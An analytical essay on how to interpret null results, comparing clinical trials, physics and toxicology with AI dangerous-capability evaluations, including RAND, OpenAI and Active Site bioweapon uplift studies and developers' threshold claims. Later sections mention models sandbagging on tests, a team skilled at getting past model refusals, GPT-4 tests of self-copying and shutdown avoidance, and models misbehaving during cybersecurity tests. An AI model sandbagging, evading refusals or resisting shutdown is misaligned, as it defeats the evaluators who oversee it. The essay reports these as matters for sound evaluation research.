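The medical counterpart of "there is no evidence that the model can do this" is a report that a trial found no significant difference between two treatments. Readers conclude that the treatments work equally well. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, explained to doctors why this is usually a mistake. "Not significant" conventionally means that a difference at least as large as the observed one would turn up more than 5 percent of the time if the treatments were really the same. A trial can produce such a result because there is no difference, or because it had too few patients to detect one.

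### A trial with too few patients

Altman and Bland's example is a trial by Sung, Yung and colleagues (1993), *Octreotide infusion or emergency sclerotherapy for variceal haemorrhage*. It compared a drug with an injection procedure in patients bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet. The researchers recruited 100 patients, but their reported calculation called for 1,800. The trial had about a 5 percent chance of a significant result whether the difference they cared about was real or there was no difference at all, so the lack of significance was almost no evidence either way. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95 percent confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

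An invented trial of the same size shows where such a wide interval comes from. Suppose treatment A stops the bleeding in 45 of 50 patients and treatment B in 42 of 50. The difference is 6 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.90 × 0.10/50 + 0.84 × 0.16/50) = 6.7 points

The 95 percent interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 6.7, so it runs from B being 7 points better to A being 19 points better. A doctor choosing between the treatments can see from this that B might be slightly better, but also that A might stop the bleeding in as many as 19 more patients in every 100. With the same cure rates and 900 patients in each group, the interval would run from 3 to 9 points in A's favor, and the difference would be significant.

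Several small trials can all miss the same effect. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five found a significant benefit. Together, the 24 trials showed a 22 percent reduction in deaths, but the lack of significance in most individual trials had long delayed recognition of the drugs' value. The problem persists. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* (2026) reanalysed 130 negative trials. For 23 of the 113 outcomes measured as ratios, the probability that the treatment was better than the control was above 90 percent.

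*Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* (2025) objects even to the phrase "no evidence of treatment differences". A trial that finds a difference of 10 units with a wide interval provides weak evidence of a difference, and the result would become significant if enough repetitions found the same difference. The paper recommends reporting the range of outcomes that fit the data. An evaluator whose uplift study finds a small, non-significant advantage for people using a model should do the same.

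### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

An ordinary significance test can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour, as Halsey (2025) notes in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. Researchers who want to show that two treatments are similar therefore use an equivalence test. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Union's medicines regulator, describes the method:

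1. Before the trial, the researchers choose a margin, Δ, which is the smallest difference that would matter.
2. They run the trial and calculate the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference.
3. They claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

A non-inferiority test checks only whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by Δ or more. To claim that it is not, researchers need the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie above −Δ. The chance of a false claim is 2.5 percent, as in an equivalence test.

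With a margin of 10 points, four invented trials would come out like this:

| Cure rates | Patients per group | 95% interval for the difference | Significant? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 84% | 50 | −7 to 19 | No | No |
| 87% and 87% | 900 | −3 to 3 | No | Yes |
| 90% and 84% | 900 | 3 to 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 96% and 76% | 50 | 7 to 33 | Yes | No |

Neither of the first two trials found a significant difference, but only the second is good evidence that the treatments are similar. The third found a real difference, but it was too small to matter by the standard the researchers set.

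Choosing the margin is the hard part. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guideline, limits the margin to the smallest benefit that the old drug reliably has over a placebo. If the old drug reliably beats a placebo by 12 points and the margin is 15, a new drug with no effect could pass. Researchers usually choose an even smaller margin to ensure that the new drug keeps a good part of the old one's benefit. For depression and some other conditions, effective drugs fail to beat a placebo so often that there is no reliable minimum benefit to base a margin on.

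The EMA also describes tests of "non-inferior safety", which aim to show that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. This form fits negative findings about dangerous abilities well. The evaluator would have to show that access to the model raises people's success at a harmful task by less than Δ. That Δ cannot be derived from a placebo trial, because deciding how much extra risk is acceptable is a policy decision rather than a statistical one.

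### Could the trial have found a difference?

Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial meant to show a difference fails without it, so the researchers have a strong reason to ensure the trial has it. But a trial meant to show similarity is more likely to succeed without it.

FDA lists faults that hide differences, such as patients who don't take the drug, who would have recovered anyway or who never had the disease. Suppose an old drug cures 90 percent of those who take it, a new one cures 70 percent, and half of patients recover with neither. If half of each group skip their pills, the cure rates will be 70 and 60 percent. With 900 patients per group, the interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 14 points. The new drug passes with a margin of 15, although it is 20 points worse for people who take it. Adding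 patients would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. (Some sloppiness works the other way, since noisy measurements widen the interval and make similarity harder to show.)

A trial that finds two treatments similar generally contains no direct evidence of its sensitivity, meaning its ability to detect a real difference between treatments. The researchers have to argue that earlier trials of the same design regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones, and that they ran this one equally well. Adding a placebo group gives a more direct check, because the old drug should beat the placebo by about its usual amount. The EMA expects researchers to plan their check in the trial protocol, and warns that a comparison with doubtful sensitivity may be impossible to interpret.

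A positive control serves part of this purpose in AI testing. The equivalent of the three-group trial would be to run the test on a model known to have the ability, a model known to lack it and the new model. If the test clearly separates the first two, a failure by the new model is evidence that it lacks the ability. The FDA's point about incentives also applies to AI testing. A developer that hopes its model falls below a threshold has less reason to repair a faulty scaffold, because the fault lowers the model's score.

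### Missing trials and flattering summaries

Even a well-run trial can mislead if its authors bury the result. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, were able to measure how often this happened because drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in support of an application. They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and compared the FDA's verdict on each with what appeared in journals:

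| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the published trials, 94 percent appeared positive, while the FDA judged only 51 percent of all the trials positive. The drugs' average effect was 32 percent larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. It was still above zero in the FDA's data, so selective publication had exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held the papers back or journals had rejected them.

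Authors can also publish a null result but draw attention away from it. Boutron and colleagues call this "spin", whatever the motive, in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010). They screened 616 trial reports and found 72 whose main outcome was clearly not significant. Of these, 18 percent had spin in the title and 58 percent in the abstract's conclusions.

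Later reviews of single fields have found similar problems. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found spin in 35 of 66 abstracts of null trials in allergy and immunology. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found it in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. Five of those included an unsupported claim that the treatments were equivalent, which is the same mistake as concluding that a model can't do a task because it failed at it.

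Spin affects even expert readers. In an experiment described in The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract of a null cancer trial written with or without spin. The clinicians were trial investigators, authors or reviewers, yet those who read the version with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial.

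An AI developer usually wants its model to fail a test of dangerous abilities, so the model's successes are at risk of going unreported, rather than the null results that go missing when a drug company wants its drug to work. A developer could leave out the one set-up in which the model succeeded, or describe a partial success as a failure. The reporting of side effects is a closer medical parallel. Turner's group found that journal reports of serious adverse events in the older antidepressant trials were often incomplete and inconsistent with the FDA's information.

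### Registration, registered reports and CONSORT 2025

The main remedy is to register the plan before anyone knows the result. In 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that it would consider a trial for publication only if researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that the World Health Organization now asks researchers to post their key outcomes within 12 months of finishing a trial. It also notes that the Declaration of Helsinki, medicine's main statement of research ethics, requires researchers to make negative and inconclusive results public as well as positive ones.

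*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a 30-item checklist for reporting randomised trials. Authors should give the registration number and date, and say where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. They should also state whether the trial was meant to show superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority, which makes it harder to present a failed superiority trial as evidence of equivalence. They should report how they chose the sample size, any important changes after the trial began, and the estimated effect with its precision, for example as a 95 percent confidence interval, and their conclusions must fit the results.

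Reporting has improved since the first of these rules. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Authors had openly reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47 percent), compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. Registration probably caused some of this improvement, although lawsuits and bad publicity may also have contributed. Companies never published six of the negative trials, five of which tested vilazodone. The American law on registering trials and reporting results was also weakly enforced, with more than $5 billion in fines left uncollected.

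For a registered report, the journal reviews the question and methods before the study begins and makes a preliminary decision to publish on that basis, so a null result can't count against the paper. More than 300 journals offered this format by 2021, but few major medical journals did.

### What physicists rule out

Particle physicists often look for things that may not exist. When they find nothing, their standard practice is to publish an exclusion limit, which states which versions of a hypothesis the experiment has ruled out and at what confidence. In 2003, after searching for the Higgs boson without finding it, physicists at the four experiments at CERN's LEP collider reported that if it behaved as the standard theory predicted, its mass was above 114.4 GeV (a unit physicists use for particle masses) at 95 percent confidence. In 2012, physicists at a more powerful collider found it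 at about 125 GeV, which was consistent with the 2003 limit but would have contradicted a report that the Higgs boson did not exist.

The LEP teams also published an expected limit of 115.3 GeV, roughly what they would typically have excluded if there were nothing to find. This let readers see that the result reflected the experiment's sensitivity and not a lucky run.

Physicists guard against such luck in their calculations too. Suppose a detector records three background events in an average run, and this time it records none. That happens about 5 percent of the time even without a new particle, and a simple test would then exclude every possible particle, including one too faint for the detector to notice. The LEP teams instead divided the probability of the result with the particle by its probability without the particle. If the particle would add *s* events on average, this gives:

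e^−(*s* + 3) / e^−3 = e^−*s*

The ratio falls to 5 percent when *s* is about 3, so, as with the rule of three, the experiment excludes only particles that would have produced at least three events. Similarly, if guessing alone would score 25 percent on a multiple-choice test and an AI model scores 18, the shortfall is bad luck and does not justify a tighter upper bound than a score of 25 would.

In searches for dark matter, the limit is a curve. Physicists plot a particle's mass against how strongly it interacts with ordinary matter, and shade the combinations they have excluded. An evaluator could report the break-in test in the same way:

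| Token budget | Network with known flaws | Fully updated network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Succeeded | Rate below 5% (0 of 59 attempts) |
| 10 million | Succeeded | Rate below 14% (0 of 20 attempts) |
| 100 million | Not tested | Not tested |

All the limits are at 95 percent confidence. The bottom row is as important as the others, because a reader who saw only "the model failed on updated networks" would not know that the row was empty. Physicists can interpolate between their measurements because theory predicts how a particle of any given mass would behave in the detector. AI evaluators have no theory that good, so they can claim limits only for the cells they tested, and any claim about the other cells needs a separate argument.

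### How toxicologists turn "no harm seen" into a limit

Toxicologists also start from a null result. They give animals different doses of a chemical and find the highest dose at which they see no harm. Then they divide that dose by uncertainty factors, traditionally 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. For the sweetener aspartame, the international expert committee on food additives started from 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day and set an acceptable daily intake of 40. Regulators may add further factors for reasons such as a short study or missing important data.

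Each factor covers a named source of uncertainty, so a critic can dispute one without rejecting the whole limit. The same is true of the separate parts of an AI safety margin. But toxicologists have decades of data on how animals and people differ, while AI evaluators have only a few years of data on models that are quickly replaced, so a conventional factor of 10 for AI would look more scientific than it was.

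The traditional method also tends to produce looser limits from weaker studies, because a study with few animals is more likely to miss harm at a high dose. Many toxicologists now prefer to fit a curve to all the doses, estimate the dose that would cause a small, preset amount of harm, and calculate the limit from the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval. A poor study then usually gives a stricter limit. METR applied the same principle to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by basing its projection on the upper end of a range of possible time horizons.

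### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A drug stays the same after its trial, but a model's measured capability can rise as elicitation improves, so a confidence interval for a model describes one set-up at one date. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. A non-inferiority trial without a placebo group assumes that the old drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials, and the EMA asks for a stricter margin where researchers expect that assumption to fail. Margins and confidence intervals are still useful for AI, as long as the report gives the date of the test and when someone will repeat it. Positive controls also need repeating, because a test that could detect an ability in last year's models may not suit the way this year's models work.

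Test tasks are rarely a random sample of the tasks that matter. Patients in trials aren't a random sample either, since they met the entry criteria and agreed to take part. But researchers randomly assign the treatments, which lets them attribute a difference between the groups to the treatment. An uplift study that randomly assigns people to work with or without a model can likewise attribute a difference to the model. A benchmark score doesn't support this inference because benchmarks involve no random assignment. Unrepresentative tasks are less of a problem for an exclusion table than for a single score, since the table lists the tasks it covers.

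Like patients, a model may respond to being tested. Trials often keep both patients and doctors from knowing who received the real drug. An evaluator can try to disguise a test, but METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise its tests fairly easily. A patient who secretly skips the pills makes the drug look more like the placebo than it is, and a model that sandbags similarly makes itself look more like a weaker model. Doctors can check for skipped pills with a blood test, but evaluators have no equally reliable check for sandbagging. Assay sensitivity therefore matters even more for AI than for drugs, and is also harder to show. A positive control that tries its best is poor evidence that the test would detect the same ability in a model that is holding back.

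AI evaluators can use trial registration with one change. An evaluator who fixed her prompts in advance, as a drug trial can fix its dose, would be committing not to look for better ones. She can instead register the margin, the final test tasks, the positive controls and the rule for when to stop, and then report every set-up she tried. To catch missing results as Turner and colleagues did, outsiders would also need an independent body to keep a list of every planned test, including those the developer ran privately.

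## How were null results on AI and biological weapons reported?

Researchers have run randomised trials to test whether a language model helps people with work relevant to biological weapons. One group uses only the internet, and the other uses the internet and a model. In January 2024, the American research organisation RAND and OpenAI each published such a study, and neither found a statistically significant difference between the groups. Both studies were small, and the summaries and headlines mostly claimed more than the data could support.

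### RAND's twelve teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which twelve teams of three played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. The exercise used two models, both from summer 2023, which RAND did not name. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

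Plans written with a model averaged 3.30 and plans written without one averaged 3.52, a difference of 0.22 points (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues printed every team's score, and these scores give a 95 percent interval for the difference from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The exercise is therefore evidence against an average gain of a full point, which on this scale separates a plan with "significant flaws" from one with "multiple flaws", but not against a gain of half a point.

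Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample was large enough to detect a change of about 1.0 point, which is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant. If models had truly improved plans by one point, an exercise of this size would have missed the improvement about half the time.

The models also had their normal safeguards. One refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to search engines. Part of the null result therefore reflects refusals rather than a lack of ability. The researchers added a team skilled at getting round refusals, and its plan received the highest score, 5.24. But only four experts scored it, without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat logs, the team seems to have owed its score to reading academic papers. Mouton and colleagues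 concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. That is probably right, so differences between teams could easily have hidden a modest effect of the models.

They offered three explanations for the null result: the participants may have been poor stand-ins for attackers, the design may have prevented anyone from writing a workable plan, or planning an attack may be hard. They acknowledged that either of the first two could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous. No group in the exercise received help that was known to work, so the exercise could not distinguish between these explanations.

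RAND described the result in several places, including the abstract that RAND circulated and a newsletter item, RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). The wording varied a great deal:

| Where | Wording | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| End of the report | "we did not identify any substantial advantage" | Test result |
| Abstract | Models "did not measurably change the risk" | Claim about risk, limited to what the exercise could measure |
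| Key findings | Attack planning "currently lies beyond their capability frontier" | Claim about what the models could do |
| Newsletter | Models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack" | Absolute claim |

The report's last paragraph also states that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The newsletter left this out and cautioned only that research should continue as the technology evolved. In remarks quoted by DailyAI, Mouton similarly said that later models might close the knowledge gap, but he treated it as settled that current ones could not.

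Besides running a significance test, the researchers read all the chat logs and saw no output that gave a team critical information it could not have found online. This is evidence about those conversations, but it hardly shows what the models could do in general.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* on 31 January 2024, six days after RAND's newsletter. In the study, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students each worked alone on five written tasks for up to five hours. Half of each group also had GPT-4, in a version from June 2023 without tools such as web browsing. The biologists used a version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version, and about 10 percent of their conversations included a refusal.

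Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers for accuracy out of 10. Access to GPT-4 raised the average by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which was "not large enough to be conclusive".

The phrase "at most" implies an upper bound, but the figures behind it were the study's best estimates. An upper bound should come from the top of the confidence interval, and OpenAI's summary did not give one. A footnote allows a rough reconstruction of the interval for the biologists. According to the footnote, a single test of total accuracy would have been significant, which with 25 people in each arm requires a standard error below about 0.52. If the footnote refers to the biologists, the top of their interval was below 1.9 points. The study would then be evidence against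 a gain of 2 points, but perhaps not against a gain of 1.5 points. OpenAI said it did not know what size of gain would be dangerous.

That footnote caused most of the argument. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, for a total of 50 comparisons, and then applied the Bonferroni correction. If it divided the usual 5 percent significance threshold among all 50, each comparison needed a p-value below 0.1 percent. With 25 people per arm, a test that strict has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 standard deviations without the correction.

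Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, objected that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that access to a model makes people more accurate. He argued that the correction had led the company to underreport a risk, probably by accident. His argument gets some support from OpenAI's own discussion, where the company wrote that missing a real danger may be much worse than a false alarm. The correction reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely. The best defence of OpenAI is that it had not singled out total accuracy as its main outcome, and choosing one after seeing the results would also have been a fault. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by naming a main outcome in advance.

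Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On all five tasks, more biologists reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it, which he likened to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task. He also cited one task where four of 25 biologists reached a high score with GPT-4, compared with one of 25 without it. Given five high scores in total, a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 would occur by chance about 17 percent of the time, and he had picked this task from the five.

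Bloomberg reported OpenAI's study under the headline *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons*, although OpenAI had measured how well people found information and had warned that information alone is not enough to create a threat. The article quoted OpenAI's statement that the result was not conclusive. It also implied that every participant with GPT-4 had the unrestricted version, which would make the students' small gain look like better evidence of safety than it was. Gizmodo was more suspicious, and Semafor quoted its view that OpenAI wanted to ease policymakers' concerns.

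Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that both RAND and OpenAI might have overstated their results, since RAND had tested planning and OpenAI had tested access to information. He also criticised OpenAI's scoring. A participant who missed an early step received no points for later ones, so someone who got nearly everything right could score about the same as someone who got nothing right. Such scoring makes real differences between groups harder to detect.

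### RAND's second publication

By contrast, Brent and McKelvey (2025) wrote in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND in December 2025, that three models from 2024 were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". They based this on past cases of people mastering difficult technical work and on dialogues in which the models gave guidance that Brent and McKelvey judged accurate. In a June 2025 working paper, they had presented their findings as a challenge to recent claims that current models posed minimal risk.

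The later paper did not correct the 2024 study, because the authors, models and methods were all different. A dialogue can show that a model will supply accurate guidance, which is a lower bound on what the model can do. But without a comparison group that has only the internet, it can't show how much the model adds, so dialogues alone don't support the word "increase" in the paper's title. The evidence doesn't show that RAND reversed itself or that models crossed a threshold between 2023 and 2024, though readers who knew only the two headline claims could easily think so.

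### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical laboratory work, whereas RAND and OpenAI had tested written work. The researchers' organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions, using harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. Staff told them the goals but not the methods. Active Site randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

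The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models managed it (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). After seeing these low numbers, the researchers also fitted a Bayesian model that pooled results from all five tasks:

| Outcome | Success rate with models, relative to internet only | 95% interval | Probability that models helped |
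|---|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, as counted | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 | Not given |
| Three core tasks, Bayesian estimate | 1.32 times | 0.69 to 2.35 | 78% |
| A typical task of this kind, Bayesian estimate | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% |

The first two rows give estimates in opposite directions for the same outcome in the same people. Only nine people completed all three tasks, so one or two more successes would have changed the first row a lot. The Bayesian estimate is more informative because it also draws on the separate tasks, and the group with models did better on four of the five. But the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than a registered one. Two of the intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.

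The p-value for the main outcome was 0.759. The researchers had chosen a one-sided test for a benefit, which gives a high p-value whenever the result leans slightly the other way, so this value is not strong evidence that models made no difference.

Which effects the trial excluded depends on whether they are measured as differences or ratios. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. The planned and predicted differences were therefore about 22 and 15 percentage points. The interval for the difference, calculated from the counts by a standard method, runs from about 10 points worse with models to 7 points better, so it excludes both. The planned and predicted ratios were 2.1 and 2.25, and the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, so it excludes neither. The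 ratio is probably the better guide for settings in which far fewer than 6.6 percent of people would succeed unaided.

Among the separate tasks, the clearest gain was in cell culture, where 69 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 63 percent of those without (p = 0.025). This second comparison is less reliable because having a model may have affected who kept coming. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, arguing that each reflected a distinct skill. OpenAI's correction would have made the second comparison non-significant too. People with models also got further through the procedures, and their completion rates were higher at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

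Hong and colleagues summarised the results by writing that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures", although people who had the models performed slightly better. This wording is much better than that of 2024 because it specifies the date of the models, the kind of user and the kind of task. But the abstract gives only a p-value for the main outcome, and readers need the interval to see that the trial could not exclude a doubling. Hong and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the trial was underpowered. It had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

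They also warn against using the result to estimate the most harm the best models could do. Their participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40 percent of those given models never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Someone more skilled with models might have got more out of them. The trial also began with Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the paper appeared in February 2026.

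### Why a developer might add safeguards anyway

While Hong and colleagues were preparing and running this trial, OpenAI was moving towards stronger safeguards. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected its coming models to reach its high-risk class for biology. OpenAI wrote that it was unacceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological threat occurred before deciding on safeguards. It later put ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code, in that class. According to *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, this classification meant that OpenAI saw a risk that the product would give novices meaningful help.

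The trial studied the same sort of people and found no significant benefit for them. This result doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, because a significance test measures how surprising the data would be if models made no difference. To decide on a safeguard, the developer has to judge how likely a dangerous amount of help is and how bad it would be to miss it.

People who agree about the trial's results can still disagree about safeguards, because they may differ on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous effect. Suppose a developer considers a doubling of novices' success rate dangerous. The published Bayesian figures for the three core tasks imply roughly a 7 percent chance that the true effect was at least that large (assuming a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits them well). If missing such an effect would be 100 times as bad as adding needless safeguards,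 the safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance is above about 1 percent. If it would be only five times as bad, the chance would have to be above 17 percent, and the developer could reasonably do without them.

A trial of mid-2025 models is also weaker evidence about the model the developer is deciding on, which may be a successor or a product with more tools. The trial measured the average effect on novices, but the developer has to worry about the few people who would gain the most from a model.

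Safeguards can also block legitimate biologists, and a precaution that no evidence could lift is hard to defend. A developer should therefore say what result would lead it to relax its safeguards. None of the three studies set an equivalence margin that could have served this purpose. If the developer required a trial to exclude a 1.5-fold increase in the completion rate, and both groups completed the core tasks at 6.6 percent, the trial would need about 660 people per group. The models would be old by the time anyone had trained and tested that many. About 40 per group would be enough for a task that about 55 percent of people complete, such as the cell culture task, but the developer would then need to argue that a model's effect on the easier task predicts its effect on the harder ones.

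Developers run their own uplift trials, which can be quicker and can use unreleased models. McCaslin and colleagues cite one from Anthropic's report on Claude 4, and warn that such trials may be worth much less if outsiders can't scrutinise the method. The Active Site trial was more open. The researchers registered their plans and published their code, so readers can see that they changed the main statistical test and lowered one success threshold before learning which participants had used a model. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which the large developers run, but the funders had no authority over the design.

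## How do developers and outside evaluators word their claims?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it called the model "ineffective" at copying itself to other computers, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The testers, from the Alignment Research Center team that later became METR, could not fine-tune the model. They also tested an earlier version, and the released one could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI disclosed these limits and called the assessment preliminary, so "ineffective" was a fair description of the test result, but it did not set an upper bound on what the released model could do.

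Developers have since become more willing to write that they cannot rule an ability out, and to add safeguards without waiting for proof.

### From ruling out to precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and better protection against theft of its weights. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold requiring these measures. It wrote that "clearly ruling out" the risk had been possible for earlier models but was not for Opus 4. In one of Anthropic's trials, people asked to plan how to obtain a biological weapon averaged 63 percent with Opus 4 and 25 percent with only the internet.

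People using Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released the same day as Opus 4, scored 42 percent. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" and gave it lighter safeguards than Opus 4. Readers could see that Sonnet 4 helped less than Opus 4 but could not tell why 42 percent was low enough.

OpenAI went further that August. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it announced that it would treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The phrase "definitive evidence" leaves open how much evidence OpenAI had, because a company can have plenty of evidence of a danger without having definitive evidence.

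This kind of precaution only works if the developer can keep its safeguards in place. Two days before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, which let anyone remove that model's safeguards. OpenAI therefore had to argue that gpt-oss was below the High threshold. It fine-tuned the model for biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and reported that even this version stayed below the threshold. METR's *Updates* page lists a review of the methods, with METR's recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Part of OpenAI's argument was that the fine-tuned model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High, so a mistake about o3 would also have weakened the case for gpt-oss.

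Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, so it planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. On biological and similar weapons, it wrote that the model did not yet "consistently or completely" get users through the key bottlenecks. That wording leaves open the possibility that the model gets some users through some bottlenecks.

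These phrases commit developers to different things:

| Wording | Example | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Claude Sonnet 4, biology | Kept the lighter safeguards |
| Below it, but past an alert level | Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyberattacks | Planned more tests and faster work on safeguards |
| Cannot rule it out | Claude Opus 4, biology | Applied the stricter safeguards |
| Cannot rule it out | OpenAI's Astra, cyberattacks, early August 2026 | Paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls |
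| Assumed above it | GPT-5, biology | Activated the safeguards for High |
| Judged above it | Astra, cyberattacks, September 2026 | Released a version limited to defensive uses |

"Cannot rule it out" and "assumed above it" can lead to the same safeguards, but neither means the developer has found that the model has the ability. Summaries can easily omit this distinction. In *AI #181*, a newsletter from August 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had "classified Astra Critical in Cybersecurity". That wording is closer to how OpenAI was treating the model than to what it had concluded when it first announced the stricter controls.

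### The hard claim moves up a threshold

A developer that takes precautions at one threshold usually still has to argue that its model is below the next. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic therefore no longer disputes the lower threshold, but it judges that the model "falls short" of the higher one, which concerns whether the model could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

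Its evidence includes automated tests and evaluations run by people. In one automated test the model designs RNA sequences, and in another it makes predictions about a virus's protein shell. A skeptic could raise the usual objections to a negative finding and add that few red teams are better than a well-funded team of specialists.

Anthropic adds that it holds this judgement "with some uncertainty". It gave the general release, Claude Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as the previous model, so readers can't tell how much uncertainty would have led to stronger ones. Its caution was visible in cybersecurity, where the new model was better at hacking, so Anthropic set its filters to block some harmless requests while it worked on making them more accurate.

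The system card also reports a result that Anthropic classified as "inconclusive". A version of the model without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns, and its score fell within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic discounted the score because the test seemed saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. Both are good reasons to doubt that the model crossed the threshold. But if a high score could not show that a model was dangerous, Anthropic should have said so before the test, as the STREAM standard recommends. Calling the result "inconclusive" was still more accurate than calling it "below the threshold".

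Anthropic has also changed how it describes the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk of such a model contributing to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By September 2026, Anthropic was calling the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low", after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The new wording shows that the estimate rose, but not by how much.

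Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the argument in more detail, as a series of numbered claims. The first is a negative finding about ability, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Of the four arguments for this claim, two on their own support only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely".

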